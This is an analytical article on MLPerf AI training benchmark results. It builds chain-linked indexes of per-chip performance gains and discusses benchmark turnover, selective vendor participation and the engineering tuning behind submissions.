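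Earlier claims are similar. BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the best results had improved by 6.8 to 11 times by June 2021. Higher transistor density would have accounted for a little more than a doubling over that period. insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2023) reports a gain of 33 to 49 times for the June 2023 round.

The other figures in the table cover shorter periods. The 2.8-fold gain on GPT-3 comes from MLCommons (2023), and the per-GPU gain on the same benchmark comes from NVIDIA's *Peak Training*. NVIDIA also compared its first A100 entries with its first H100 entries, using eight GPUs in each case. The last three rows come from MLCommons (2025). The annual rates are calculated from the dates of the rounds.

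| Period | Benchmark | Gain | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2018 – June 2021 | Several | 6.8–11 | 2.2–2.6 | Best results |
| Dec 2018 – June 2023 | Oldest ones | 33–49 | 2.2–2.4 | Best results |
| Dec 2018 – Nov 2023 | Oldest ones | 32–49 | 2.0–2.2 | Best results |
| June 2023 – Nov 2023 | GPT-3 | 2.8 | 11.8 | Record time |
| June 2023 – Nov 2024 | GPT-3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Per chip, Hopper only |
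| July 2020 – Nov 2022 | Most improved one | 6.7 | 2.3 | 8 chips |
| Nov 2024 – June 2025 | Stable Diffusion | 2.28 | 4.1 | 8 chips |
| Nov 2024 – June 2025 | Llama 2 70B | 2.10 | 3.6 | 8 chips |
| Nov 2023 – June 2025 | RetinaNet | 1.43 | 1.25 | 64 chips |

Moore's law describes a single chip, so it is a poor standard for judging record times, which also depend on the number of chips used. GPT-3 is the clearest case. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, told VentureBeat that its fastest training time improved 2.8-fold between June and November 2023. NVIDIA set the November record of 3.92 minutes with 10,752 H100s, three times as many chips as in the largest system in June, so performance per chip fell by about 7%. Between June 2023 and November 2024, Hopper's per-GPU performance on GPT-3 improved by a factor of only 1.3, compared with the 1.63 that Moore's law would have given.

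The claims from June 2025 are fairer because they hold the number of chips fixed. But they cover less than a year, and five new processors had become available since the previous round, including NVIDIA's first Blackwell chips. MLCommons also says that older benchmarks improved less. At 64 chips, the object detector RetinaNet improved by a factor of 1.43 in 19 months, compared with the 1.73 that Moore's law would have given. Gains on the oldest benchmarks had already slowed by 2023, since the top of their range was 49 in both June and November.

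In the chart MLCommons uses to illustrate its comparison, the slope of each benchmark's curve is evidence of progress, but the curve's height is partly an assumption. The chart plots relative performance over time above a line for Moore's law, as Kanter explained to AIwire (2024). Each benchmark starts on that line at the date of its introduction, according to the caption in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). GPT-3 arrived four and a half years after the first round, so it would start at about 4.8. Its measured gain of 2.8 times would then take it to about 13, with the factor of 4.8 coming only from its late start.

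Jotup's *MLPerf Results Show Rapid AI Performance Gains* repeats a statement from the round that introduced GPT-3 that improvements are "1000-fold in some areas" compared with an early baseline. The best results had improved by at most 49 times at that point, so the baseline must have been much slower than the best entries of 2018, perhaps the unoptimized reference code. This makes the figure useless for measuring a trend.

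### Benchmarks added and retired

No training benchmark was in use for the whole period from 2018 to 2026. The calendar below combines the original list from Mattson and colleagues, MLCommons' record of when each retired benchmark last appeared, and the announcements of later rounds.

| Round | Added | Last appearance |
|---|---|---|
| v0.5, Dec 2018 | ResNet-50, SSD, Mask R-CNN, GNMT, Transformer, NCF, MiniGo | NCF |
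| v0.6, July 2019 | – | – |
| v0.7, July 2020 | BERT, DLRM | GNMT, Transformer |
| v1.0, June 2021 | RNN-T, 3D U-Net | – |
| v1.1, Dec 2021 | – | SSD |
| v2.0, June 2022 | RetinaNet | – |
| v2.1, Nov 2022 | – | DLRM, MiniGo |
| v3.0, June 2023 | GPT-3, DLRM-dcnv2 | – |
| v3.1, Nov 2023 | Stable Diffusion | Mask R-CNN, RNN-T |
| v4.0, June 2024 | Llama 2 70B, R-GAT | 3D U-Net |
| v4.1, Nov 2024 | – | GPT-3, ResNet-50 |
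| v5.0, June 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | BERT, Stable Diffusion |
| v5.1, Nov 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Flux.1 | R-GAT, RetinaNet |
| v6.0, June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.1 405B, DLRM-dcnv2 |
| v6.1, Nov 2026 | Qwen3.5 397B, DLRMv4 | – |

ResNet-50 lasted longest, at almost six years. The oldest benchmark still in use is Llama 2 70B, which dates only from June 2024.

MLCommons replaces models to keep up with the field, and the replacements are usually much bigger. The record time for a task therefore falls for a few years and then jumps. According to NVIDIA, the record for BERT, a small language model, was 0.3 minutes in v5.0. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, started at 5.2 minutes, 17 times as long. For image generation, the record rose from 1.04 minutes on Stable Diffusion to 12.5 minutes on Flux.1. The record for GPT-3 was 3.92 minutes in v3.1, while Llama 3.1 405B took 20.8 minutes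 when it was introduced.

### How to chain the rounds together

Statisticians have the same problem with consumer prices, because the goods people buy change over the years. Their solution is a chain-linked index, which compares each period only with the next one, using whatever the two have in common, and then multiplies the results. For MLPerf, the steps are:

1. Take two rounds and list the benchmarks they share, leaving out any whose model or quality target changed.
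2. For each shared benchmark, find two results on similar numbers of chips.
3. Divide the old time by the new time to get a speedup.
4. Take the geometric mean of the speedups, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. This is the link between the two rounds.
5. Repeat for the following rounds and multiply the links.

Step 4 uses the geometric mean because speedups are ratios. If one benchmark becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests progress, while the geometric mean is 1, which means no overall change.

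NVIDIA's results from 2019 to 2022 make a convenient worked example because the company published times per accelerator as well as record times. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Breaks Eight AI Performance Records* (2019) reproduces the 2019 figures, which come from a single server with 16 V100 GPUs. The next round's figures, from NVIDIA, are for the newer A100. All are in GPU-hours, which are chip-minutes divided by 60.

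| Benchmark | Task | v0.6, V100 | v0.7, A100 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Object detection | 25.39 | 10.95 | 2.32 |
| SSD | Object detection | 3.04 | 1.36 | 2.24 |
| GNMT | Translation | 2.63 | 1.04 | 2.53 |
| Transformer | Translation | 2.61 | 1.05 | 2.49 |

The four speedups multiply to 32.6, and the fourth root of that is 2.39.

MLPerf dropped both translation benchmarks after v0.7, but it had just added BERT and the recommender DLRM. The next two links use BERT, DLRM and ResNet-50, with figures NVIDIA published for v1.1 and v2.0. All of these results are on the A100.

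| Benchmark | v0.7 to v1.1 | v1.1 to v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| BERT | 2.1 | 1.26 |
| DLRM | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| Geometric mean | 1.77 | 1.13 |

The index from v0.6 to v2.0 is 2.39 × 1.77 × 1.13, or about 4.8. The two rounds were three years apart, so the annual rate is the cube root, 1.68. The doubling time is

*doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) ÷ log(annual rate)*

which gives 16 months.

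This is faster than Moore's law, which would have given a factor of 2.8, but much slower than the published claims. The last two links both use the A100 and multiply to 2.0, which is more than two years' worth of Moore's law progress without a new chip. The index therefore measures the performance NVIDIA's engineers could get from one GPU, including gains from better software, and anyone using it to track hardware has to separate out the hardware's share afterwards.

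### How much the measure changes the rate

The same method works on record times. Two benchmarks, Mask R-CNN and GNMT, have record times in both v0.6 and v0.7 and did not change between those versions. The Mask R-CNN record fell from 18.47 minutes to 10.46 and the GNMT record from 1.8 minutes to 0.71, which makes the first link 2.12. From v0.7 to v2.0, NVIDIA's records improved by factors of 5.66 on DLRM, 4.48 on BERT and 2.38 on ResNet-50, which makes the second link 3.92.

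A third version of the index leaves out each benchmark's first round to avoid the rapid gains that engineers often make while learning to run a new model. BERT and DLRM first appeared in v0.7, so this version excludes their gains between v0.7 and v1.1 and uses only ResNet-50 for that link.

| Measure, v0.6 to v2.0 | Total gain | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record times | 8.3 | 2.0 | 12 months |
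| Per chip | 4.8 | 1.68 | 16 months |
| Per chip, without first rounds | 3.7 | 1.54 | 19 months |
| Moore's law | 2.8 | 1.41 | 24 months |

Compounded over ten years, the record-time rate of 2.0 times a year would give a gain of about 1,000-fold, while the lowest per-chip rate, 1.54, would give about 75-fold.

Record times are also a poor guide to what a typical user would get. NVIDIA's fastest BERT run in v2.0 took 0.21 minutes (13 seconds) on 4,096 GPUs, a count that NVIDIA gives in a separate post. Finishing that quickly took 860 chip-minutes, nearly seven times the 127 that a small system used in the same round.

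Submitters can also stop trying to set records. BERT's best time in NVIDIA's list was 0.3 minutes in v5.0, 43% longer than three years earlier, even though chips had not become worse. Most likely nobody thought it worthwhile to use thousands of newer GPUs on a benchmark that was about to be retired.

### Testing the index for weak points

When a link has only three shared benchmarks, each one has a large influence. The combined gain from v0.7 to v2.0 is 2.0×, but it falls to 1.74× without BERT and rises to 2.37× without ResNet-50. The annual rate for the whole index ranges from 1.61× to 1.78×, depending on which benchmark is left out. This range is tolerable, and it is a better guide to the uncertainty than the noise in individual scores. It would have been wider if the benchmarks that NVIDIA's engineers found hardest to speed up had been missing.

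Recent rounds don't have many more benchmarks in common. Each pair of adjacent rounds since v5.0 has shared five. Two benchmarks are enough to connect 2018 to 2026, with ResNet-50 used up to v4.0 and Llama 2 70B after that, but the resulting trend would measure image classification in the first part and language-model fine-tuning in the second.

An overlooked change to a single benchmark can distort the long-run trend. In the first round, MiniGo, which learns to play the board game Go, used a small 9-by-9 board and had to predict 40% of professional moves. MLCommons' later target is a 50% win rate against a saved version of the model. NVIDIA's time per GPU rose from 3.65 hours in v0.6 to 39.96 in v0.7 despite a faster chip, so the harder version almost certainly arrived in v0.7. Including MiniGo in the first link would cut it from 2.39 to 1.24 and erase most of the gain from a new generation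 of GPUs.

BERT has a problem that is harder to spot than such a large jump. Dividing NVIDIA's published times per GPU for v0.7 and v2.0 gives a speedup of 3.09, but NVIDIA lists 2.69. For the record times, the division gives 3.86, but NVIDIA lists 4.48. NVIDIA's listed speedups for ResNet-50 and DLRM match the published times, so this is not a general difference in method. Most likely, something in the BERT test changed and NVIDIA corrected for it. The index above uses NVIDIA's ratios. Using the raw times would raise the annual rate from 1.68 to 1.71.

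BERT and DLRM show the expected pattern of large early gains. Per chip, BERT became roughly 1.9 times as fast and DLRM roughly 1.75 times as fast between v0.7 and v1.0, but each gained only about 10% more by v1.1. Second-round gains on later benchmarks have been much less regular. The table gives the improvement in best time from each benchmark's debut to the next round. The Llama 2 and R-GAT figures come from Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training*, the Stable Diffusion figure from VentureBeat, and the last three from NVIDIA's lists of records.

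| Benchmark | Debut | Gain by the next round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | v3.0 | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | v3.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | v4.0 | 1.26 |
| R-GAT | v4.0 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | v5.0 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | v5.1 | 1.17 |
| Flux.1 | v5.1 | 0.73 |

System size explains the extremes, since the GPT-3 record used three times as many chips as before and the Flux.1 record used fewer than half as many. Llama 2 70B gained much more in its third round, when Blackwell arrived, than in its second. Leaving out first rounds is therefore a useful check on an index, but it can exclude real progress when a new chip and a new benchmark arrive close together.

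The Llama 3.1 405B figure is lower than the 2.7-fold gain NVIDIA announced over earlier Blackwell entries, because NVIDIA's v5.0 list includes a faster time than those entries, 20.8 minutes, presumably from a large Hopper cluster.

MLCommons tends to drop benchmarks whose results have stopped improving or that no longer attract entries, which raises the average improvement among those that remain. The records from v5.0 to v6.0 show this effect. The v5.1 and v6.0 figures come from NVIDIA, and all times are in minutes.

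| Benchmark | v5.0 | v5.1 | v6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.8 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DLRM-dcnv2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| R-GAT | 0.84 | 0.84 | retired |
| RetinaNet | 1.4 | 1.4 | retired |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5.2 | 4.46 |
| Flux.1 | – | 12.5 | 17.1 |

Between v5.0 and v5.1, the five shared benchmarks improved by an average factor of 1.23. Working backward from the v6.0 list would keep only three of them and give 1.42. Including every benchmark that two rounds share, even if it was dropped soon afterward, avoids this bias. Comparisons between later rounds still lack the dropped benchmarks, which improved more slowly, and there is no good way to fill in results that nobody submitted.

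An unchanged time can also mean that nobody tried to beat it. NVIDIA's list for v5.1 cites one entry from v5.0, so at least one of those records was carried over.

The record-time index for the full year from v5.0 to v6.0 is 1.30, below the Moore's law rate. Record times overstated the gain per chip in 2019–2022, but here they probably understate it, because the Flux.1 record came from a smaller system and runs that last only 24 or 40 seconds leave little time to save.

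### Bringing the index up to date

NVIDIA's announcements for the first few rounds after v2.0 are a poor basis for extending the per-chip index because they mostly give the gain on the most improved benchmark. In v2.1, for example, the H100 was "up to" 2.6 times as fast as the A100 in its latest results. Treating that figure as the average gain would raise the index to 12.4 and the annual rate to 2.1. Assuming no gain from the H100 would lower the rate to 1.6. A proper link for v2.1 has to come from the individual results in MLCommons' tables.

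The end point matters for the same reason. An index that stops just before a new chip generation will show slower progress than one that stops just after. It is best to start and finish at the same stage of a chip's life. The 2019–2022 index roughly does this, because the V100 in 2019 and the A100 in 2022 were each about two years old.

For the past year, we can compare two systems' debut results. The GB300 first appeared in v5.1, in November 2025, and Vera Rubin in v6.1, a year later.

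Only two benchmarks have best results on equal numbers of NVIDIA GPUs in v5.1 and v6.0. Llama 2 70B took 0.40 minutes on 512 GPUs in both rounds, and the recommender went from 0.71 minutes to 0.67 on 64 GPUs. The link between these rounds is therefore 1.03, which is within the noise. For v6.0 to v6.1, the speedups of Vera Rubin over GB300 that NVIDIA measured in v6.1 can substitute for a cross-round comparison. The geometric mean of these speedups is 1.63 on the five benchmarks that the rounds share. This is probably a little low because it leaves out any software gains on the GB300 between June and November.

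Together, the links give a rate of 1.68 for the year, the same as in 2019–2022. Excluding DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss 20B, which were new in v6.0, lowers it to 1.58. The match with the earlier period is partly luck, because a fine-tuning run that uses 512 GPUs for 24 seconds is a poor measure of improvements in chips or software. AMD's MI355X became 1.19 times as fast on that benchmark between the same two rounds. If NVIDIA's true gain was as large, the annual rate would be about 1.9.

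A reasonable estimate is therefore that performance per NVIDIA GPU, including software improvements, has recently grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year, doubling every 13 to 18 months. This estimate is based on only one year of results from the company with the most entries.

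## Allowing for which companies submit results

The estimate of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year applies to NVIDIA's GPUs. Estimating a rate for AI hardware in general would also require results from other chip makers, but those results have large gaps because each company decides whether to enter MLPerf, on which benchmarks and with how many chips.

### Who submits

Participation in the training rounds has grown since 2024. A dash means no figure.

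| Round | Organizations | NVIDIA's partners | Results | Share on NVIDIA chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1, November 2024 | 17 | – | 155 | – |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 20 | 15 | – | – |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 24 | 19 | 227 | 87% |
| v6.1, November 2026 | – | 19 or 20 | – | 80% |

The v4.1 counts come from AIwire (2024), and the v5.1 counts come from insideHPC and NVIDIA. MLCommons' press release *CORRECTION* (2026) lists the 24 organizations in v6.0. What The Chip Happened counted 227 closed-division results in that round, 197 of them (87%) on NVIDIA chips. The 80% figure for v6.1 is weaker evidence because it comes from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's blog, which carries a warning to verify important information. It may also count submissions rather than results, so a change of unit could partly explain the apparent fall from 87%.

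MLCommons describes v6.0 as a record for diversity. The round had 95 different systems, 60% of them with more than one node, and the number of cloud systems had more than doubled since v5.1. The 13 types of accelerator, however, seem to have come from only two companies, NVIDIA and AMD. Judging by the partner lists and statements from the round, 12 of the other 22 organizations entered only NVIDIA chips, seven entered both makes, and three (MiTAC, tinycorp and Vultr) entered only AMD chips. The growth in participation therefore comes mostly from additional companies that sell or rent out the same chips.

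Those companies have their own reasons to take part. What The Chip Happened points out that cloud companies use MLPerf to attract customers. TTA, a Korean nonprofit, wanted to make Korean server and accelerator vendors more visible abroad. Some entries are unflattering, such as Fujitsu's reported time of about 30 minutes for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, which 8 GB300s finished in 5.6 minutes. Fujitsu was demonstrating a server design that keeps the GPUs in separate boxes.

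Entries from server and cloud companies help show whether others can reproduce a chip maker's scores, but they add little independent evidence about how fast chips are improving. A change in which chips these companies enter can even look like progress. GB300 was 5.4 times as fast as H200 on Llama 2 70B, according to What The Chip Happened, which implies that 8 H200s take about 30 minutes. Suppose ten companies enter 8-GPU systems, half with each chip. The average time is 17.9 minutes. If nine of the ten enter GB300s in the next round, the average falls to 8.1 minutes, a 2.2-fold improvement with no new chip or software.

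This is a realistic concern, because 136 of the 227 results in v6.0 used GB300 or the closely related B300. The participants also change quickly. Fujitsu, Netweb and ScitiX were among NVIDIA's partners in v6.0 but are not on Koparkar's list for v6.1, which adds Crusoe, Firmus and the University of Florida. (Koparkar gives the total as 20 but names 19.) Using the best result for each chip at a given system size avoids most of the problem.

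### Google's absence and return

Google helped found MLPerf but has entered its own chips only intermittently. In the inference suite, it entered its Trillium TPU in v5.0, in April 2025, but no TPU in v5.1 that September or in v6.0 the following April, according to *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, by the technology writer taekim. In Training v6.0, Google entered only the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark and used NVIDIA GPUs. In MLCommons' collection of statements, Google says it "intentionally focused" on that benchmark because the model resembles those its customers use, which doesn't explain why it entered no TPUs.

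The gap does not mean that Ironwood, the TPU that followed Trillium, was slow. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gives the first third-party inference results for the chip, from the research firm's own benchmark, InferenceX. The test used Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model, in FP8. When each user received 20 tokens per second, an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens per second in total, against 8,903 for NVIDIA's B200 and 8,925 for the B300, according to 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*. NVIDIA's chips kept an advantage when they used FP4, which Ironwood does not support natively. SemiAnalysis worked closely with Google's engineers, so the software was probably better tuned than an ordinary customer's, but matching the B200 under those conditions still shows that Ironwood was fast enough to enter MLPerf.

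Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said on a podcast that no one was using InferenceX to show the performance of other chips. About six months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) recalled the remark while presenting Google's results on four models. The remark was accurate at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting how Ironwood would perform.

Google entered Ironwood in Training v6.1. Some of its ten results came from NVIDIA GPUs, although 格隆汇's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) credits all ten to Ironwood. On the new reinforcement learning benchmark, 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes. Code generation and training ran at the same time, so the training chips spent less than 3% of the run waiting.

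NVIDIA's best time on its reinforcement learning benchmark was 10.44 minutes, with 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. If both results are in the closed division, they can be compared by chip-minutes:

| System | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 640 Ironwood | 18.02 | 11,533 |
| 1,024 Vera Rubin | 10.44 | 10,691 |

Ironwood's record time was 1.7 times as long as the Vera Rubin system's, but it used only 8% more chip-minutes. The chip-minute gap would probably be wider at equal size, because the Vera Rubin system was 60% larger and will have lost more efficiency to communication.

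### AMD's partial coverage

AMD enters regularly but covers fewer benchmarks than NVIDIA. In Training v6.0, AMD (2026) reports results on three of the seven benchmarks: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Flux.1. What The Chip Happened also finds results on AMD chips for only those three, but Vultr says it submitted a closed-division result for gpt-oss 20B on AMD's MI355X. Vultr may have later withdrawn the result, or What The Chip Happened may have missed it, so the official table is worth checking.

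The benchmarks without AMD results mostly needed many chips. The smallest DeepSeek-V3 entry in v6.0 used 256 GPUs, and AMD had not entered a system with more than one node in any training round before v6.0. Cost also keeps other companies from entering these benchmarks. MLCommons introduced gpt-oss 20B partly for organizations that lack the resources to train the largest models, and only NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Azure entered systems of 2,048 GPUs or more.

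Companies also choose which of their chips to enter, and this can badly distort a comparison. On Flux.1, 64 of AMD's MI325X GPUs took 92.4 minutes and 64 of NVIDIA's B300s took 46.7. AMD did not enter its newer chip, the MI355X, on that benchmark, so these results are not good evidence of a twofold gap between the two companies.

Oracle's Flux.1 entry used an even older AMD chip, the MI300X from 2023. The system had 512 GPUs, as many as NVIDIA's largest Flux.1 submission. AMD says it matched the scale of NVIDIA's largest training submission, but NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs in the same round. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) reports that the MI300X system took 74.43 minutes to train Flux.1, while 512 GB300s took 17.11.

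A year earlier, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* suggested that AMD was one generation behind NVIDIA, because the MI325X had matched the H200 on language-model fine-tuning. That was a fair reading of the result, but it relied on a single benchmark that AMD had chosen to enter.

AMD's inference results show how quickly a company can fill a gap in its submissions. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that in Inference v6.0, AMD had no results for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-VL and entered the video generator Wan 2.2 only in the open division. An AMD representative told taekim that the company intended to submit DeepSeek-R1 results in the future. It did so in the next round, five months later, and took the top scores with its 512-GPU cluster, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The cluster used the MI355X, which AMD had already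 entered in April on other models, so the chip could run DeepSeek-R1 well, at least once the software was ready.

### Intel, Amazon, start-ups and Chinese companies

Intel submits results, but not for chips that compete with NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs. In Inference v6.0 it entered Arc Pro GPUs, which it sells for workstations and small local systems, and Xeon 6 processors. Intel says it is the only maker of server processors to submit results for a CPU working alone. More than half of the entries in that round used a Xeon as the host processor.

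Amazon was not among the 24 organizations in Training v6.0, even though it designs its own Trainium accelerators. Chip start-ups are also largely missing. Cerebras had an author on MLPerf's founding paper but was absent from Inference v6.0, where all the accelerators came from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. That round therefore included no Chinese-designed chips, such as Huawei's. ScitiX's training entry in June used NVIDIA B200s.

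None of these absences is strong evidence about speed. Some of the companies may have slow chips, while others may already have enough customers or prefer a different test. Shan and colleagues say that InferenceX has results for an OpenAI chip called Jalapeño and will soon add Trainium and chips from the start-up SambaNova. Those results would be better evidence than a missing MLPerf result, but readers can't add them to an MLPerf trend because the tests differ.

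### How selective entry changes an average

An invented example shows the effect on a trend. Five companies each make a chip, and every chip becomes 1.2 times as fast in a year. A company publishes a result only if its chip is at least 1.5 times as fast as a common reference chip.

| Chip | Speed in year 1 | Speed in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| B | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.56 |
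| D | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| E | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Geometric mean of all five | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| Geometric mean of published results | 1.79 | 1.93 |

The published average is too high in both years, but it grows by a factor of only 1.08 instead of 1.20 because C's entry in year 2 pulls it down. If only A had published in year 2, the average would have grown by a factor of 1.34, which is too high. Selective entry therefore tends to make a typical chip look faster than it is, but it can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

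Comparing only the companies that entered both times fixes the problem here, since A and B each improved by exactly 1.2. With real results it is only a partial fix, because a company with a disappointing new chip may skip a round, so the companies that enter both times may have improved more than the rest.

### What the results can still establish

A verified record shows that a system could train the model at least that fast, so it sets a lower limit on the best possible speed at that date. How close that limit is to the best possible speed can depend on whether one company submits results. If CoreWeave had not submitted results to Training v6.0, the record time for DeepSeek-V3 would probably have been about 50% to 65% longer, because NVIDIA's own 8,192-GPU system used the older GB200.

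The ratio of two records overstates progress if the earlier record was far from what was possible at the time and the later one was close, and understates it in the opposite case. The ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on progress.

Selective entry affects NVIDIA's own series much less. The company had results on every benchmark in Training v6.0 and v6.1, and it was the only one to cover all the new models and scenarios in Inference v6.0. It can still choose the size of its systems and hold back weak results, but it cannot have improved its average much by skipping the benchmarks that suit its chips least. So 1.6 to 1.9 times a year is still a reasonable estimate for NVIDIA GPUs.

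Wide coverage does inflate the number of benchmarks won, another common statistic. NVIDIA counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, which The Decoder reports is nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Some of those wins were unopposed. For example, only NVIDIA's platform had results on Flux.1 in Training v5.1.

For the industry as a whole, the results cannot pin down a rate. If the number of chips stays the same, the average gain is

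*industry gain = s × NVIDIA's gain + (1 − s) × everyone else's gain*

where *s* is NVIDIA's share of the computing power in use at the start of the year. MLPerf gives a decent estimate of NVIDIA's gain but not of the other two quantities. The 80% or 87% of entries that use NVIDIA chips is not a measure of *s*, because an entry with eight GPUs counts as much as one with 8,192. The table assumes that NVIDIA's gain is 1.7 and that everyone else's is somewhere between 1.2 and 2.5. Those last two numbers are guesses.

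| NVIDIA's share of computing power | Lowest industry gain | Highest industry gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 2.10 |

A defender of the NVIDIA series could reply that NVIDIA's rate is the one that matters because the company sells so many of the world's AI chips. The first row supports this, because when NVIDIA's share is 80%, even a large error about the other chips changes the answer only modestly. The reply works well for forecasting what a typical cloud customer will be able to rent.

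It works less well for the companies that train the most capable models, because several of them rely heavily on chips that NVIDIA does not make. Google has trained and run every generation of its Gemini models on TPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has committed to over a million TPUs, including more than 400,000 that it is buying outright, and uses them mainly for training. Shan and colleagues also name OpenAI, Meta and Oracle as customers. Anthropic's commitment was public by November 2025, a year before Google's Ironwood results in Training v6.1, so dating the chip by those results would place it far too late in the trend.

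A forecast for these companies needs a separate rate of improvement for TPUs. The Ironwood tests on InferenceX suggest that TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs perform similarly when both use FP8, but a comparison at one date can't show how fast TPUs are improving. Google's last TPU entry in the inference suite before its two-round absence used Trillium, and its Ironwood entries in v6.1 were in training, so these entries provide no shared benchmark for comparing the two generations. Google could make a comparison between generations possible by entering its eighth-generation TPU on the reinforcement learning benchmark that Ironwood has already run.

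## Allowing for the engineering put into each submission

Engineers can spend months tuning one model to run fast on one system before submitting the result to MLPerf. Most owners of the same chips do much less tuning, so MLPerf trends reflect chips running close to their best. This matters more if the forecaster wants to know the speed that typical users get, or if the benefit of tuning has changed over time.

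### What tuning consists of

AMD documented the engineering behind its Training v6.0 entries in detail, publishing a description of its optimizations and a guide to reproducing the results. Its fastest Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B entries each used one server with eight MI355X GPUs.

A lot of the effort went into kernels. Arunachalam and colleagues used faster kernels for attention and for encoding the position of each token. They also fused operations, combining several kernels into one so that the GPU doesn't write intermediate results to memory and read them back. For example, converting numbers to FP4 takes six steps, and AMD's software does all six in one kernel.

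Matrix multiplications need a different kind of tuning. A GPU splits each large matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the dimensions of the matrix. AMD worked out good settings in advance for the matrix sizes in each language model and stored them in files.

AMD got two of its smaller gains on Flux.1 by compiling whole blocks of layers together and by recording a full training step once and replaying it. With replay, the host processor no longer had to launch each kernel separately.

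The switch from FP4 to FP8 on Llama 2 70B depends on the benchmark's fine-tuning method, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. Before training, the software saves an FP8 copy of the original parameters in the host's memory. At the switch, it deletes the FP4 parameters from the GPUs and loads the copy. Ordinary training would change the original parameters, so the copy would soon be out of date.

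AMD trained Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 32. The reference runs needed about 11% more data at that size than at 16, so the larger batch shortens training only if it raises throughput by more than that.

AMD did not split Llama 3.1 8B across GPUs, so its entry offers little evidence about communication between them. NVIDIA's guide to its v5.0 entries is more useful here. Its configuration for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs spreads each copy of the model over 64 GPUs, dividing each layer among four GPUs, the stack of layers into eight stages and each input into two parts. With 64 GPUs in each of eight racks, one copy can fit in each rack and keep its heaviest traffic on the rack's fast links. Another setting makes the GPUs exchange data while they compute.

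These steps vary in how useful they are to other people:

| Tuning step | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Faster attention kernels | Anyone running a similar language model on the chip |
| Fused FP4 conversion | Anyone training in FP4 on the chip |
| Recording and replaying a training step | Many users, especially if their model has many small operations |
| Saved FP8 copy | Users who fine-tune without changing the original parameters |
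| Tile settings | Users whose models have the same matrix sizes |
| Timing of the switch to FP8 | Users with the same model and data |
| Batch size and learning rate | Users with the same model, data and number of GPUs |
| Division of the model among GPUs | Users with the same model and a similar cluster |

The normalization kernel that gave AMD most of its gain on Flux.1 could help many people, since the Llama models and many others use the same operation. AMD doesn't break down its gains on the language models this way, so it is unclear how much of those gains would carry over to another model.

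### Rules against benchmark-specific tricks

MLPerf allows this much tuning because, as Mattson and colleagues argue, AI systems are too diverse to compare fairly using the same code, or even the same hyperparameters. It does try to exclude software that customers can't get and optimizations that work only on the benchmark.

An entry in the available category cannot depend on private code. Under MLPerf's rules from the v4.0 period, submitters can use any version of an open-source program from its official repository, plus proposed changes that support a particular type of chip. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* rule out nightly releases, which are automatic builds that developers may not have fully tested. The software in an available entry can still be newer and harder to put together than the stable release most people install.

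MLCommons' *Inference Rules* ban software that detects a benchmark and behaves differently for it, as well as optimizations that encode information about the content of the test inputs. Tile settings like AMD's would probably be allowed under these rules, because another model with the same matrix sizes could use them too, but in practice they mostly help the models AMD tuned them for.

Changing the model itself can bring much larger gains, which is why the closed division forbids it. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* reports that removing 21% of the layers of Llama 3.1 405B raised inference throughput by 82%. If every layer takes the same time, that cut would raise throughput by only about 27%, so something else must have helped, such as larger batches.

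A program checks the format of closed training entries, and then rival submitters read the code. If the committee upholds an objection, the submitter has to fix the problem. If the fix isn't good enough, the committee can ask for the entry to be moved to the open division or withdrawn. The committee can also waive a fix that would change performance by less than 2%, so a published score may reflect a small violation.

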